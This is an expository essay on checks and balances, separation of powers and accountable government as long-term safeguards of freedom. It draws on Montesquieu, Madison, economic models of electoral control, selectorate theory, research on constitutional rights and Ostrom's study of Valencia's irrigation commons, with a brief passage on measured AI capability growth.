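# Checks and Balances and Accountable Government as Long-Term Safeguards of Freedom

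## What are checks and balances, and what freedom are they meant to protect?

Checks and balances are powers that let one body in a government block, review or punish the acts of another. For example, a president can veto a bill, a senate can refuse to confirm a judge, and a court can annul a decree. They usually accompany the separation of powers, which assigns lawmaking, execution and judging to different bodies, and accountable government, in which office-holders must answer for their acts and can lose their posts over them. Many free countries also leave some powers with communities, such as towns, federal states or associations of farmers who share an irrigation canal. These arrangements all exist to stop any person or group from dominating everyone else. Judging whether they could keep doing so for a very long time requires history and economics as much as law.

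Yuval Levin's *The Separation of Powers* traces the idea that government has three functions to Aristotle, who in the fourth century BC listed them as making laws, carrying them out and judging cases. Aristotle did not insist on keeping them apart, because the freedom of the citizen was not his main concern. The argument that freedom depends on dividing these functions came about two thousand years later, chiefly from a French nobleman and an American politician.

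### Montesquieu's case for dividing power

The Baron de Montesquieu (1689–1755) thought people were prone to selfishness, pride, envy and the pursuit of power, and doubted that reason had much influence on them, according to the Online Library of Liberty's *Montesquieu and the Separation of Powers*. He therefore expected that people with power would tend to abuse it and push it as far as they could. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748; passage reprinted in the National Constitution Center's *Constitution 101 Resources*), he concluded that "power should be a check to power".

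Montesquieu, in *Of the Constitution of England*, the most famous chapter of that book, defined political liberty as a tranquillity of mind that comes from each person's belief in his own safety. This requires a government arranged so that "one man need not be afraid of another". He argued that a body that both makes and executes the laws can pass tyrannical laws in order to execute them tyrannically. A judge who also legislates has arbitrary control over the life and liberty of the people he judges, because he can make the rules he applies. A judge with executive power has the force of an oppressor. If the same people held all three powers, he thought, no liberty would remain.

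Montesquieu wrote that most European kingdoms were moderate because the king made and executed the laws but left judging to his subjects, so even a partial division of powers did some good. Venice had a separate council for each of the three powers, but this helped less than it should have because the members of all three came from the same nobility. Separate offices do little when one group fills them all, and the same problem arises wherever a single disciplined party controls every branch.

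Montesquieu also wanted the powers to be able to check each other. The king could veto laws and decide when the legislature met. The legislature could examine how ministers had carried out its laws and put them on trial, though it could not try the king. Juries drawn from the people for a short time would judge cases, so that citizens would fear the office and not the man. Parts of the scheme have aged badly. He wanted a hereditary chamber of nobles, and he denied the vote to people whose position was so low that he thought they had no will of their own. The chapter's modern editor remarks that it has little to do with how English government worked in the mid-eighteenth century. It is therefore better read as a design than as evidence that the design had worked.

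### Madison's answer to paper limits

Forty years later, Americans argued publicly over the design. A convention in Philadelphia had drafted a federal constitution for the United States in 1787, and opponents complained that it broke Montesquieu's rule by mixing the branches. The Senate would share in appointments and treaties, and the president would share in legislation. James Madison, a member of the convention, replied in the New York newspapers under the name Publius, which he shared with Alexander Hamilton and John Jay.

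In *The Federalist 47* (January 1788), Madison conceded that the accumulation of legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands was "the very definition of tyranny", whether those hands were one, few or many, and whether they held power by inheritance or by election. But he disputed the strict reading of Montesquieu, under which the branches had to be entirely separate. In England, Montesquieu's own model, the king vetoed laws, made treaties and appointed judges, and the House of Lords was the highest court of appeal. Madison concluded that the rule could only mean that nobody who holds the *whole* of one power may also hold the whole of another. He then reviewed the American state constitutions and found none that kept the branches entirely apart, even where the drafters had sworn to do so. Maryland's constitution declared that the three powers should be "forever separate and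 distinct", but it let the legislature choose the governor.

In *The Federalist 48*, Madison asked whether clear constitutional boundaries between the branches, which he called "parchment barriers," would hold against people who wanted to cross them. He used Virginia and Pennsylvania to show that they had not. Virginia's constitution clearly separated the powers, but the governor and judges depended on the legislature for their pay, and some of them for their jobs, so resisting it was too risky. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of the state, reported that legislators had repeatedly decided rights that should have been left to the courts and were getting used to directing the executive. He wrote that the legislature's 173 members "would surely be as oppressive as one" despot, and it did not console him that the voters had chosen them. In Pennsylvania, an official council reviewed the government's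 conduct in 1783 and 1784. It found that the legislature had passed many laws without first printing the bills for the public, violated trial by jury, changed judges' salaries that the constitution had fixed, and decided cases that belonged to the courts.

Madison concluded that in a republic the legislature was the branch that most needed watching. It had the widest and vaguest powers, it alone could tax, and its popular mandate made its members confident. That judgment fitted the 1780s, when state governors were weak, but it fits less well where executives command large armies, police forces and bureaucracies. His general point about written limits on power does not depend on which branch is the greatest threat.

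In *The Federalist 51*, published in February 1788, Madison's remedy was to give the people in each branch both the legal means to resist the other branches and a personal reason to use them. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A senator who guards the Senate's powers also guards his own importance, so the system does not need him to be selfless. Madison derived several practical rules from this. Members of one branch should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of another, and as little control as possible over their pay. The framers should split the legislature into two chambers with different modes of election, because it is the strongest branch in a republic. The executive is weaker, so it should have a veto, though perhaps not an absolute one. Judges are an exception to the rule about appointments, because they need special qualifications and because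 a judge with a permanent post soon stops feeling dependent on whoever appointed him.

Madison called dependence on the people, through elections, the primary control on government and described the divided institutions as "auxiliary precautions". He appealed to recent experience in Virginia and Pennsylvania, where elected assemblies had overrun the other branches. Economists and political scientists have since built formal models of how elections and divided institutions work together.

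### Several rules under one name

Cass Sunstein's *The Separation of Powers Is a They, Not an It* (2025) divides the separation of powers, which lawyers speak of as a single principle, into six prohibitions. The legislature may not execute the laws or judge cases, the executive may not legislate or judge cases, and the courts may not legislate or execute the laws. Each prohibition needs its own justification, and each could turn out to be mistaken in some time or place.

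One check is the ban on legislators executing the law. When Congress makes something a crime, prosecutors in another branch decide separately whether to charge anyone, so two branches must agree before a citizen can be prosecuted. Sunstein regards this as a crucial safeguard, but he also describes a drawback. An executive that is lazy, corrupt or influenced by an industry can leave a clean-air law unenforced, and people who count protection from dirty air as part of their liberty will then see the need for the executive's agreement as a threat to it.

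The argument for keeping judicial power from the other two branches is that they have an interest in upholding their own actions. Legislators who have just voted for a statute are unlikely to find it unconstitutional, and an agency that rules on the legality of its own regulation is judging its own case. The United States Supreme Court relied on a related argument in 2024, when it overturned a forty-year-old doctrine that required courts to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Sunstein argues that all such arguments are predictions about how institutions will behave. The prediction here would be wrong if judges pursued their own policies and legislators took the constitution very seriously.

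His example of the opposite extreme is Germany, where the Enabling Act of March 1933 transferred legislative power to Hitler's government. The following year the jurist Carl Schmitt defended Hitler's killing of political rivals by arguing that a true leader is always also a judge. Madison had worried about a legislature seizing the powers of other branches. Limits that exist only on paper are no better at preventing a legislature from giving away its own powers, as the German parliament did.

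Checks can also conflict with the strict separation of powers. In an impeachment trial, the Senate does a court's work, and in vetoing a bill, an executive takes part in lawmaking. Levin describes such breaches of separation as marginal and defensive, giving each branch a modest means of restraining the others within their own territory so that none can absorb the rest.

Parliamentary countries go much further in mixing the branches. In Britain, Canada, India or Japan, the prime minister holds office because a majority in parliament supports the government, and most ministers sit in parliament. The later record of countries such as Canada, Norway and New Zealand counts heavily against Montesquieu's claim that liberty would end if a group of people selected from the legislature held the executive power. The English journalist Walter Bagehot, writing in 1867, thought the near-complete fusion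 of executive and legislative power was the secret of the English constitution's efficiency.

In parliamentary systems, where the executive and legislature are not fully separate, the legislature checks the government through its power to dismiss it. On 28 March 1979 the British House of Commons passed a motion of no confidence in James Callaghan's government by a single vote, and a general election followed. In Germany the Bundestag can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor at the same time, so a majority that agrees only on removal cannot act. An American president serves a fixed term, which Congress can cut short only through impeachment by the House and conviction by two thirds of the Senate. The parliamentary check is weak when the prime minister's party is large and obedient. Restraint must then come from courts, a second chamber, provinces or the next election. In September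 2019 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Boris Johnson had acted unlawfully when he advised the Queen to suspend Parliament for five weeks. Montesquieu had warned that an executive could become absolute if the legislature went a long time without meeting.

### Three places to put the restraint

Both systems combine controls exercised by voters, public bodies and local communities. Suppose a governor diverts money meant for roads. Voters can vote him out, but only on election day and only if they find out. An auditor, a court or a legislative committee can act without waiting for an election, provided its members are independent of him. Political scientists often call control by voters vertical accountability and control by other public bodies horizontal accountability. Community authority differs from both because a town that owns and pays for its own roads depends less on the governor and can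 maintain them without holding him to account.

In Madison's account of the American federation, the people divide power between the states and the national government, then divide each share among branches, which gives what he called a "double security". But he thought freedom could be less safe in a small society, where one faction can easily become a majority and oppress the rest. He expected this to happen in Rhode Island if it stood alone. A large republic, he argued, contains so many interests and sects that an unjust majority is hard to form.

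### Freedom from interference and freedom from domination

Philosophers disagree about the kind of freedom that checks and balances protect. On one account, a person is free to the extent that nobody interferes with her by force, threat or punishment. Isaiah Berlin gave this idea its usual name, negative liberty, in a 1958 lecture. In *Republicanism* (1997), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit defended a rival account, which he calls freedom as non-domination. On this account, a person is free only when nobody has the power to interfere in her choices at will, even if that power would never be used.

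The two definitions of freedom differ in the case of a slave with a kind master. He never beats her, lets her work as she likes and leaves her alone for years. If freedom means the absence of interference, she may be as free as her neighbours. In Pettit's sense she is unfree, because everything she enjoys depends on her master's continuing good will, and she would be wise to watch his moods and flatter him. Conversely, a tax interferes with a citizen, but it need not dominate him if he and his fellow citizens control the people who impose it.

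Defenders of negative liberty, such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that their account can explain what is wrong here. The slave cannot insult her master *and* keep her comforts, so some combinations of actions are already closed to her, and the more likely he is to interfere, the less free she is. Pettit answers that she would still depend on his permission even if the likelihood of interference were close to zero. They disagree about whether a power that its holder will almost certainly never use makes the person under it less free. If it does not, a reliably benevolent autocrat could in principle serve freedom as well as a constitution does; otherwise, he could not. The two views differ less in practice over long periods, because kind masters die and their power passes to heirs who may be less kind.

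Montesquieu falls somewhere between the two camps. A contented slave might have the tranquillity of mind Montesquieu describes, but Montesquieu's demand that nobody need fear another fits Pettit better. Sunstein finds two aims in the American constitution, a private realm that government may not enter and a right to self-government. He quotes Abraham Lincoln's 1854 remark that "no man is good enough to govern another man, without that other's consent", an objection that would apply to even the kindest master.

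### How long is long?

Claims about the long-term value of these institutions can refer to very different spans of time. A claim about decades concerns whether a particular government survives its next few crises and ambitious leaders. Over centuries, the economy, weapons and population that surrounded its founding all change, and the institutions must adapt or give way. A claim about the far future, thousands of years or more, concerns whether any arrangement of divided and removable power could persist or keep being rebuilt, and no existing constitution is a sufficient guide to that. Small risks add up across these spans. An institution with a constant 1 percent chance of ending each year would have a 74 percent chance of lasting thirty years, a 37 percent chance of lasting a century, and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a millennium.

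Even over decades, much depends on how far artificial intelligence can do the work that governments and companies now need people for. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a system completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that the abilities that bear on AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the leading models' time horizon doubled every four months on METR's original chart, and that the November update, which added much longer tasks, found some abilities still improving exponentially. AI lags behind on work that calls for judgment.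 Newsroom America adds that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI systems designed for them useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has had similarly uneven results. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that by November OpenAI's agents were completing 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but failing three quarters of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. People at the company still set the research priorities and decide whether to release a system.

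## How do elections and divided powers restrain those who govern?

A governor who could divert the road money has to weigh what he would gain now against what he would lose if voters dismissed him. The economist Robert Barro modelled that choice in 1973, and *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn, 1986) extended the model to voters who cannot see what their representatives do. Both models treat politicians as self-interested agents whom the public hires and can decline to rehire. Ferejohn's voters ignore campaign promises, because nobody can enforce them, and judge incumbents only by results.

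### The price of good behaviour

In a stripped-down version of the model, the governor can seize an amount R once and lose office at the next election, or take a smaller amount r in every term and stay. Economists call r a rent: what an office-holder takes for private benefit beyond what voters would allow if they controlled him completely. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight he gives to the next term compared with the present one. Taking r in every term is then worth

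r + dr + d²r + … = r/(1 − d).

An officeholder restrains himself if taking r every term, discounted by a factor of d per term, is worth at least as much to him as stealing R once and leaving. This requires r/(1 − d) ≥ R, or r ≥ (1 − d)R. If R = 100 and d = 0.9, r must be at least 10. If voters allowed him only 5 a term, staying in office would be worth only 50, so he would steal the 100 and leave. Elections in this model therefore limit theft but don't end it.

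If d falls to 0.5, voters have to tolerate a rent of 50, and if it falls to zero, the governor takes everything. Impatience is only one reason d might be low. Suppose a governor weights the next term at 0.9 but has a one in five chance of losing office however well he behaves, perhaps because of a recession or a coup. His effective d is 0.72, and the rent voters have to tolerate rises to 28. Voters therefore have less control over governors when elections remove them for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

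Anything that makes office more attractive strengthens this restraint. Suppose the governor enjoys prestige worth 10 to him in every term, including one in which he steals. Staying honest with a rent of 1 is then worth 11/(1 − 0.9) = 110, the same as stealing 100 and enjoying the prestige once, so the rent needed to keep him honest falls from 10 to 1. A salary of 10 has the same effect on theft, but the public pays it, which brings the total cost to 11. The gain is mainly that the payment is open and lawful.

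The prospect of re-election cannot restrain an official whom the law bars from standing again. If voters foresee this, they will refuse to elect anyone to a last term. The term before it then becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier term, back to the first. Barro suggested that parties could reward good conduct in a last term with later appointments. The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed a pension that an official forfeits for misconduct; a pension worth 90 would cut the gain from seizing 100 to 10. Ferejohn preferred to think of the competitors as parties, which outlast their leaders and have a reason to discipline them.

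For elections to restrain politicians, losing office must also be a real loss to them. Ferejohn argued that voters lose control as a defeated politician's chance of returning rises, because defeat is then only temporary. This happens when two parties take turns in government. He concluded that voters would do better with several parties, or by holding individual candidates responsible and never re-electing those they have voted out.

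### What voters cannot see or agree on

Voters rarely know how much their government contributed to a good or bad year. In Ferejohn's model, an official sees how favourable conditions are and then decides how hard to work, while voters see only the combined result and re-elect him if it meets their standard. He coasts if the standard is too low and gives up in all but the best years if it is too high. In Ferejohn's simplest example, the standard that serves voters best is worth the official's effort only when conditions are in the better half of their range, so he loses office half the time.

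Gieczewski and Li (2023), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control: a comment*, found a mistake in this solution. Ferejohn had kept the bar for re-election constant, but voters in his model do better if they start with a higher bar and lower it over time. Because re-election will get easier, the office is more worth keeping, so the official works harder at the start. In the same example, if a dismissed official cannot return, his chance of re-election rises from 50 percent towards about 68 percent.

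Even fully informed voters will put up with some theft if they dislike the alternative. Persson and Tabellini (1998), in *The size and scope of government*, built this into a model of party competition in which parties are imperfect substitutes because they differ in ideology. For example, a voter who expects the opposition's programme to cost her 30 will keep a governor who takes 20.

Voters have even less control when they are divided. Suppose a governor needs the votes of two districts out of three, and each demands 10 in spending in return for re-electing him. He pays two of them and ignores the third, so the third has reason to lower its demand to 9. The next district left out then asks for 8. Ferejohn showed that this undercutting continues until every demand reaches zero and voters have no control over the governor. They regain control if they agree to judge him by how the whole state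 has fared, as many seem to do in practice. Ferejohn left open how voters come to agree on a common standard.

### How many supporters a leader needs

Ferejohn's governor needs the support of a majority, but many rulers need the support of far fewer people. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, argues that the number of supporters a ruler needs explains much of the difference between good and bad government. Their "selectorate theory" distinguishes the selectorate, everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, from the winning coalition, the people whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

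Suppose a leader has 1,000,000 to spend. He can divide it among his supporters or spend it all on a public good, such as clean water or honest courts, that is worth 50 to each resident.

| Size of winning coalition | Each supporter's share of the cash | Value of the public good to each supporter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 50 |
| 20,000 | 50 | 50 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 50 |

A leader who depends on 100 supporters can buy far more loyalty with cash than with clean water. If he depends on 500,000, the water is worth twenty-five times as much to each supporter as a share of the cash would be, so even a purely selfish leader will provide it. People who voted against him drink the water too, so his need for a large coalition can benefit those outside it. This protection is weaker wherever a leader can direct spending to particular districts or ethnic groups, because he can then serve half the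 country and leave out the rest.

A supporter's loyalty also depends on the size of the selectorate. If a ruler needs 100 supporters out of a selectorate of 1,000,000, and a successor would choose a new 100, a supporter who defects has one chance in 10,000 of a place in the new coalition. She will stay loyal for a payment much smaller than 10,000, and the ruler can keep the difference. If the coalition is 500,000 out of the same million, she has an even chance under the successor and will leave more readily. This gives dictators a motive to hold elections in which everybody votes but few votes matter, because the electorate supplies potential replacements for current supporters.

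The statistical evidence for the theory is weaker than its arithmetic. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone reanalysed the data in 2008 and found that many of the effects credited to coalition size disappeared once they controlled properly for democracy. The theory's originators replied with new tests that supported much of the theory. Large coalitions nearly always come with free elections, courts and a free press, so their effects are hard to separate.

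### Getting rid of failures

Another defence of elections applies even if politicians are honest. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper proposed to replace the question of who should rule with the question of how to stop bad or incompetent rulers from doing too much damage. He valued democracy because it lets people dismiss a government without bloodshed. Voters do not need to know how to run a waterworks to notice that the taps have run dry. They can then vote out the government responsible and let another try something different.

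The political scientist Adam Przeworski defended a modest view of democracy in 1999. He argued that even if elections did not select better leaders, they would let rivals take turns in power without fighting, because a party that loses today can expect another chance to win.

Popper's argument requires less of voters than most theories of democracy do, but voters may fall short even of this. Andrew Healy and Gabriel Lenz (2014) found that Americans want to judge a president on the whole term but rely heavily on the economy in the election year, partly because figures for that year are easier to find. Voters may therefore blame a government less for harm it does early in its term. The evidence is weaker for Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels's claim that beach towns in New Jersey punished President Woodrow Wilson in 1916 for a series of shark attacks. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall reassessed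 that claim in 2018 and found little evidence that shark attacks affect presidential elections.

Voters also have to know who was responsible for a failure. G. Bingham Powell and Guy Whitten (1993) compared elections in 19 industrial democracies and found that economic results affected a government's vote much more where one party was clearly in charge than where several shared power. Popper preferred two-party systems for this reason. In Ferejohn's model, having several parties works better, because the losers in a two-party system can expect to return to office. Having more parties may therefore make defeat a harsher punishment but leave voters less sure whom to punish. Dividing power among several public bodies also makes responsibility harder to trace, so the division has to bring some benefit in return.

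### Making two bodies agree

A constitution sets out who may decide and by what procedure, but it cannot specify every decision in advance, which leaves room for abuse. In *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997) found that separating the executive from the legislature helps voters if the two bodies have conflicting interests and policy requires the agreement of both.

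Using the earlier numbers, suppose the second condition fails, and the governor and the assembly can each draw on the same treasury of 100 without the other's consent. Either could empty it alone, so voters who want both to behave have to leave each of them 10 a term, for a total of 20, twice what they would leave a single ruler. Each also has a reason to take the money before the other does. Economists call this a common-pool problem, like that of fishing boats emptying a shared sea. An earlier version of the paper, *Separation of powers and accountability* (1997), warned that separation can harm voters if it creates such a problem.

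Persson and Tabellini's 1998 lecture describes a budget process that limits how much legislators can take for themselves. Three legislators each represent one district. One proposes the total tax, another later proposes how to spend it, and each proposal needs two of the three votes. The legislator in charge of spending and one ally could take the entire budget for themselves, though they would then lose their seats. To prevent this, voters have to let them keep some of the money, a rent equal to the budget minus the combined value the two place on re-election. If each values re-election at 20 and the budget is 100, the rent is 60. If the legislator in charge of taxes holds the budget to 50, the rent falls to 10.

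The politician who sets taxes has good reason to keep them low. Any revenue beyond the cost of public services and the unavoidable rent goes to other politicians or to his colleague's district. His own voters pay for it and gain nothing, so they will punish him for high taxes. If he could share in the surplus, he would no longer keep taxes low, which is why the interests of the separate governing bodies have to conflict.

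Dividing power between an executive and a legislature can also give voters information they would not otherwise get. An executive that wants a larger budget may exaggerate the cost of a road, and legislators who would rather spend the money elsewhere have a motive to expose the exaggeration.

These benefits come with drawbacks. In the budget model, the legislator in charge of spending counts only his own district's gains from a public good, a third of the total, so the country gets too little of it. *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2013) argues that some voters support removing checks because checks may make politicians cheaper to bribe. Adding reviewers also does not always make review more thorough. Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?* describes an office that circulated proposals so widely that everyone assumed somebody else would read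 them carefully, and sometimes nobody did.

Presidential countries do not necessarily have more effective checks than parliamentary ones, although Miller (2026), in *Changing the Rules of the Game Requires Defending Government*, observes that American civics lessons largely equate checks and balances with the separation of powers and with having a president. Persson and Tabellini found, in data from around 1990, that presidential democracies had smaller governments than others with similar incomes, trade and populations, but a government can be small and still misuse money. Robinson and Torvik (2008), in *Endogenous Presidentialism*, assumed that presidents have more power over their own coalitions than prime ministers do, and in their model presidential systems had more rents and fewer public goods. Effective checks depend on who needs whose consent. Persson and Tabellini classed France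 as parliamentary, despite its elected president, because the cabinet drafts economic laws and cannot survive without support in the National Assembly.

### When one party holds every branch

Madison expected office-holders to defend the powers of their own branch. The American law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that office-holders mostly defend their party instead. A senator's career depends on voters who choose by party label, and she can lose her seat if she weakens a president from her own party. Congress therefore checks the president much less when his own party controls it.

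Donald Trump's impeachment trials support much of this. In February 2020, 52 of the 53 Republican senators voted to acquit him on both charges. A year later, after the attack on the Capitol, seven of the 50 Republican senators voted to convict, bringing the total to 57 votes, ten short of the required two thirds. Evidence on routine oversight is more mixed. David Mayhew found in *Divided We Govern* (1991) that between 1946 and 1990 Congress exposed executive misconduct about as often under one-party control as under divided control. Douglas Kriner and Liam Schwartz later found that divided control increased investigations.

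Levinson and Pildes's argument undermines Madison's account of officials' motives more than it undermines the model of Persson and colleagues, which requires a conflict of interest between the two bodies but allows it to come from any source. Party competition creates that conflict when rival parties control the two bodies. If one disciplined party controls both, the requirement that both agree becomes a formality, as it was among the Venetian nobles whom Montesquieu described.

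Some checks survive one-party control. Judges appointed by earlier governments may still be on the bench, and legislators who fear for their seats can turn on an unpopular leader. British Conservatives did so when they forced out Margaret Thatcher in 1990 and Boris Johnson in 2022, so the next election restrained the government through its own party. Levinson and Pildes also recommended giving powers to the opposition. Germany already lets a quarter of the Bundestag's members compel it to open an inquiry, even if the governing majority objects.

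### The danger of deadlock

Branches of government that can block each other may also keep the government from working. The Spanish political scientist Juan Linz made the best-known version of this criticism in *The Perils of Presidentialism* (1990). A president and a congress can both claim to speak for the people, and when they disagree, no democratic principle settles which of them is right. The president's fixed term makes this worse, because while a parliament can dismiss a government that has lost its majority, a president and a hostile congress may remain deadlocked for years. The deadlock tempts presidents to rule by decree and soldiers to intervene.

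Chile is the standard example. Salvador Allende won the presidency in 1970 with about 36 percent of the vote and faced an opposition majority in Congress that was too small to remove him. The armed forces overthrew him in September 1973. A newsletter essay, *Unchecked and unbalanced*, claims that presidential government has failed in every Latin American country that tried it, but Costa Rica has been a presidential democracy since 1949.

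In *Presidentialism, Parliamentarism, and Democracy* (2007), José Antonio Cheibub agreed with Linz that presidential democracies had collapsed more often, but he gave a different reason. Many had followed military dictatorships, and their officers remained ready to rule again. Once he accounted for this, the choice between a president and a prime minister made little difference to whether a democracy survived. Parliamentary systems can also concentrate power quickly. In Hungary in 2010, Viktor Orbán's alliance turned about 53 percent of the vote into two thirds of the seats, and the following year it passed a new constitution without needing any opposition votes.

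Arithmetic partly supports the narrower complaint that many vetoes prevent useful laws. If each body independently approves 90 percent of good bills and 30 percent of bad ones, three bodies together pass 73 percent of the good bills and under 3 percent of the bad. With six, almost no bad bills pass, but only 53 percent of the good ones do. The first few vetoes stop most bad bills, so adding more mainly blocks good ones. The calculation assumes that the bodies judge independently, since six that follow the same party's orders protect no better than one.

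However, simple multiplication leaves out how politicians and voters adjust to the rules. Stephenson and Nzelibe (2010), in *Political Accountability Under Alternative Institutional Regimes*, compared a president who decides alone with one who needs Congress's assent and one who may choose whether to seek it. Voters who fear a president is biased use elections as a crude way to offset the bias, rewarding some policies and punishing others. They do this less when Congress can check him, and adding a congressional veto does not necessarily affect how likely policy is to change.

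Deadlock still does clear harm. Much of the United States federal government closed for 43 days in October and November 2025 because Congress had not agreed on spending. Vetoes can also leave people exposed to private violence. The House of Representatives passed anti-lynching bills in 1922, 1937 and 1940, and southern senators stopped each one by using or threatening the filibuster, a way of blocking a vote by prolonging debate. If freedom means that nobody holds unchecked power over anyone else, a veto that shields violent people from the law makes others less free.

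### Do these constraints protect rights?

Comparisons between countries suggest that partial constraints do little to reduce repression. Christian Davenport and David Armstrong (2004) studied 147 countries from 1976 to 1996 and found that moving towards democracy made no discernible difference below a certain threshold. Above it, more democracy went with less repression. Daniel Hill and Zachary Jones (2014) then tested how well the supposed causes of repression predicted it in data held back from their statistical models. Most added little, though some features of legal systems performed well. They also warned that some measures of democracy partly record whether a government represses its opponents, which builds in a link with repression.

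The effect of written rights is easier to isolate. The law professors Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg have tested whether putting a right into a constitution improves respect for it. *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016) examined six political rights, and their book *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020) covered eight rights of several kinds. There they found no link with better practice for five rights that people exercise individually: free speech, freedom from torture, freedom of movement, education and healthcare. They did find a link for three that people exercise through organisations: freedom of religion and the rights to form unions and political parties.

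*Our theory on how rights matter in a nutshell* argues that a protester who fears standing alone may stay at home, and that an organisation can assure her others will come. Unions, churches and parties exist for other purposes, but they have members and a reason to fight when a government attacks them. In most countries, the right to free speech has no such organisation to defend it.

Long lists of rights may even do harm. In *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation*, Chilton and Versteeg (2025) counted how many of 102 possible rights each constitution contained and compared the totals with a score for how governments behaved, in up to 198 countries between 1946 and 2018. Having a constitution with many rights (the 90th percentile) rather than few (the 10th) was associated with a score about half a standard deviation worse. They then followed countries through 96 adoptions of new constitutions.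 The quarter whose constitutions had the most rights ended up scoring about a third of a standard deviation below the rest.

Governments cannot afford to fulfil every right on a long list, and because rights often conflict, a ruler can break one in the name of another. Russia's 1993 constitution is among those with the most rights, and Chilton and Versteeg found that Vladimir Putin's government used the protection of children, the family and human dignity to justify restricting free speech and gender equality. The public does not seem to expect this danger. In a survey of more than 4,000 Chileans before the 2022 referendum on a draft constitution, most planned to reject the draft but still thought that more rights were better.

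Chilton and Versteeg acknowledge that they cannot prove that the extra rights caused the decline. Countries adopt constitutions in times of upheaval, and people with the most to fear from their rulers may demand the longest lists of rights. Comparing each country before and after adoption controls for fixed differences between countries, but not for the effects of the crisis that produced the new constitution. Still, the results are evidence against the hope that a longer list of rights will protect people by itself, which Madison had already doubted. The results are more favourable for rights that help people organise, though Chilton and Versteeg compare even these to "speed bumps", which can slow a government bent on repression but may not stop it.

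## What do local and community authorities add?

Like unions and churches, towns and the states within a federation can resist a national government that attacks people's rights, but they have more means to do so, including elected officials, tax revenue and often a police force.

### A second government to turn to

Madison's "double security" depended on the state and national governments restraining each other, or, as he wrote in *Federalist 51*, "The different governments will controul each other." He had explained in *Federalist 46* how the states could restrain the national government. Their officials could refuse to cooperate with federal officers, their legislatures could create legal obstacles, and several states acting together could make a federal policy very hard to carry out.

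In the 1850s, several northern legislatures forbade their states' officials and jails to help enforce the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which required the return of people who had escaped from slavery. The federal government had few officers of its own, so this made the law harder to enforce. American law still protects this kind of refusal. In 1997 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not order local police to run background checks on gun buyers. States can also legislate where Congress has not, as several have recently done for AI developers.

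A local government cannot restrain a central government that can take it over. Prussia, which held about three fifths of Germany's population, had an elected government led by Social Democrats and a large police force. In July 1932 Chancellor Franz von Papen removed that government by emergency decree. Its ministers went to court instead of resisting, and the court left Papen in control of the police. When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, his party easily took over the Prussian police.

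### Sharing water without a ruler

A community can also limit a ruler's power by managing its own affairs. One traditional argument for strong central authority is the common-pool problem, in which people who share a resource, such as herders with a pasture or officials with a treasury, each have a reason to take too much. Many economists concluded that only a state or a private owner could prevent this. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, described communities that had prevented it themselves, some for centuries.

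One of Ostrom's cases is the dry plain around Valencia in eastern Spain, where farmers share river water through a network of canals. On 29 May 1435, 84 farmers from two of the canals met in a monastery to approve written rules. Some of the rules dated from before 1238, when a Christian army took the city from its Muslim rulers. Ostrom estimated that farmers there had been meeting to make rules and choose officials for at least 550 years, and probably nearly 1,000.

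Farmers around Valencia take irrigation water in a fixed order, from the head of a channel to its tail, when water is scarce, as it usually is. Each farmer may use as much as his crops need, provided he wastes none, but if he is not ready to open his gate when the water arrives, he waits for the next round. The farmers on each canal elect a chief officer, the syndic, who must himself own and farm land on that canal. Every Thursday the syndics of seven canals sit as a court outside a door of Valencia's cathedral. They hear disputes in public and without lawyers. The syndic of the canal concerned steps aside, and the others decide at once.

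The specific rules in Ostrom's cases differed widely, so she looked for more general features that the lasting institutions shared. She proposed eight "design principles", the last of which applies only to larger systems.

| Design principle | How it works in Valencia |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Fields that had irrigation before 1238 carry a right to water; other land has a lesser right or none |
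| Rules that fit local conditions and match benefits to contributions | Separate procedures apply in times of plenty, low water and drought, and those who get more water pay more |
| Users have a say in changing the rules | Farmers with water rights meet to elect officials and revise the rules |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | Guards patrol the canals, and farmers watch one another |
| Penalties rise with the offence | Each canal has its own scale of fines and damages |
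| Cheap and quick ways to settle disputes | The water court sits every week |
| Outside authorities accept the users' right to organise | Governments leave daily enforcement to the farmers |
| Several layers of organisation | Each canal runs itself, and the seven syndics decide together on shared problems |

Stealing water in a dry season could save a farmer's whole crop, yet few farmers seem to have done it. Surviving books from Castellón, a district with a very similar system, record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486, each a few pennies at most. Ostrom estimated that the district's roughly 1,000 farmers had about 25,000 opportunities a year to steal water, compared with about 200 recorded thefts, a rate of 0.8 percent. Even if the guards caught only one thief in four, farmers would have passed up about 97 percent of their opportunities to steal.

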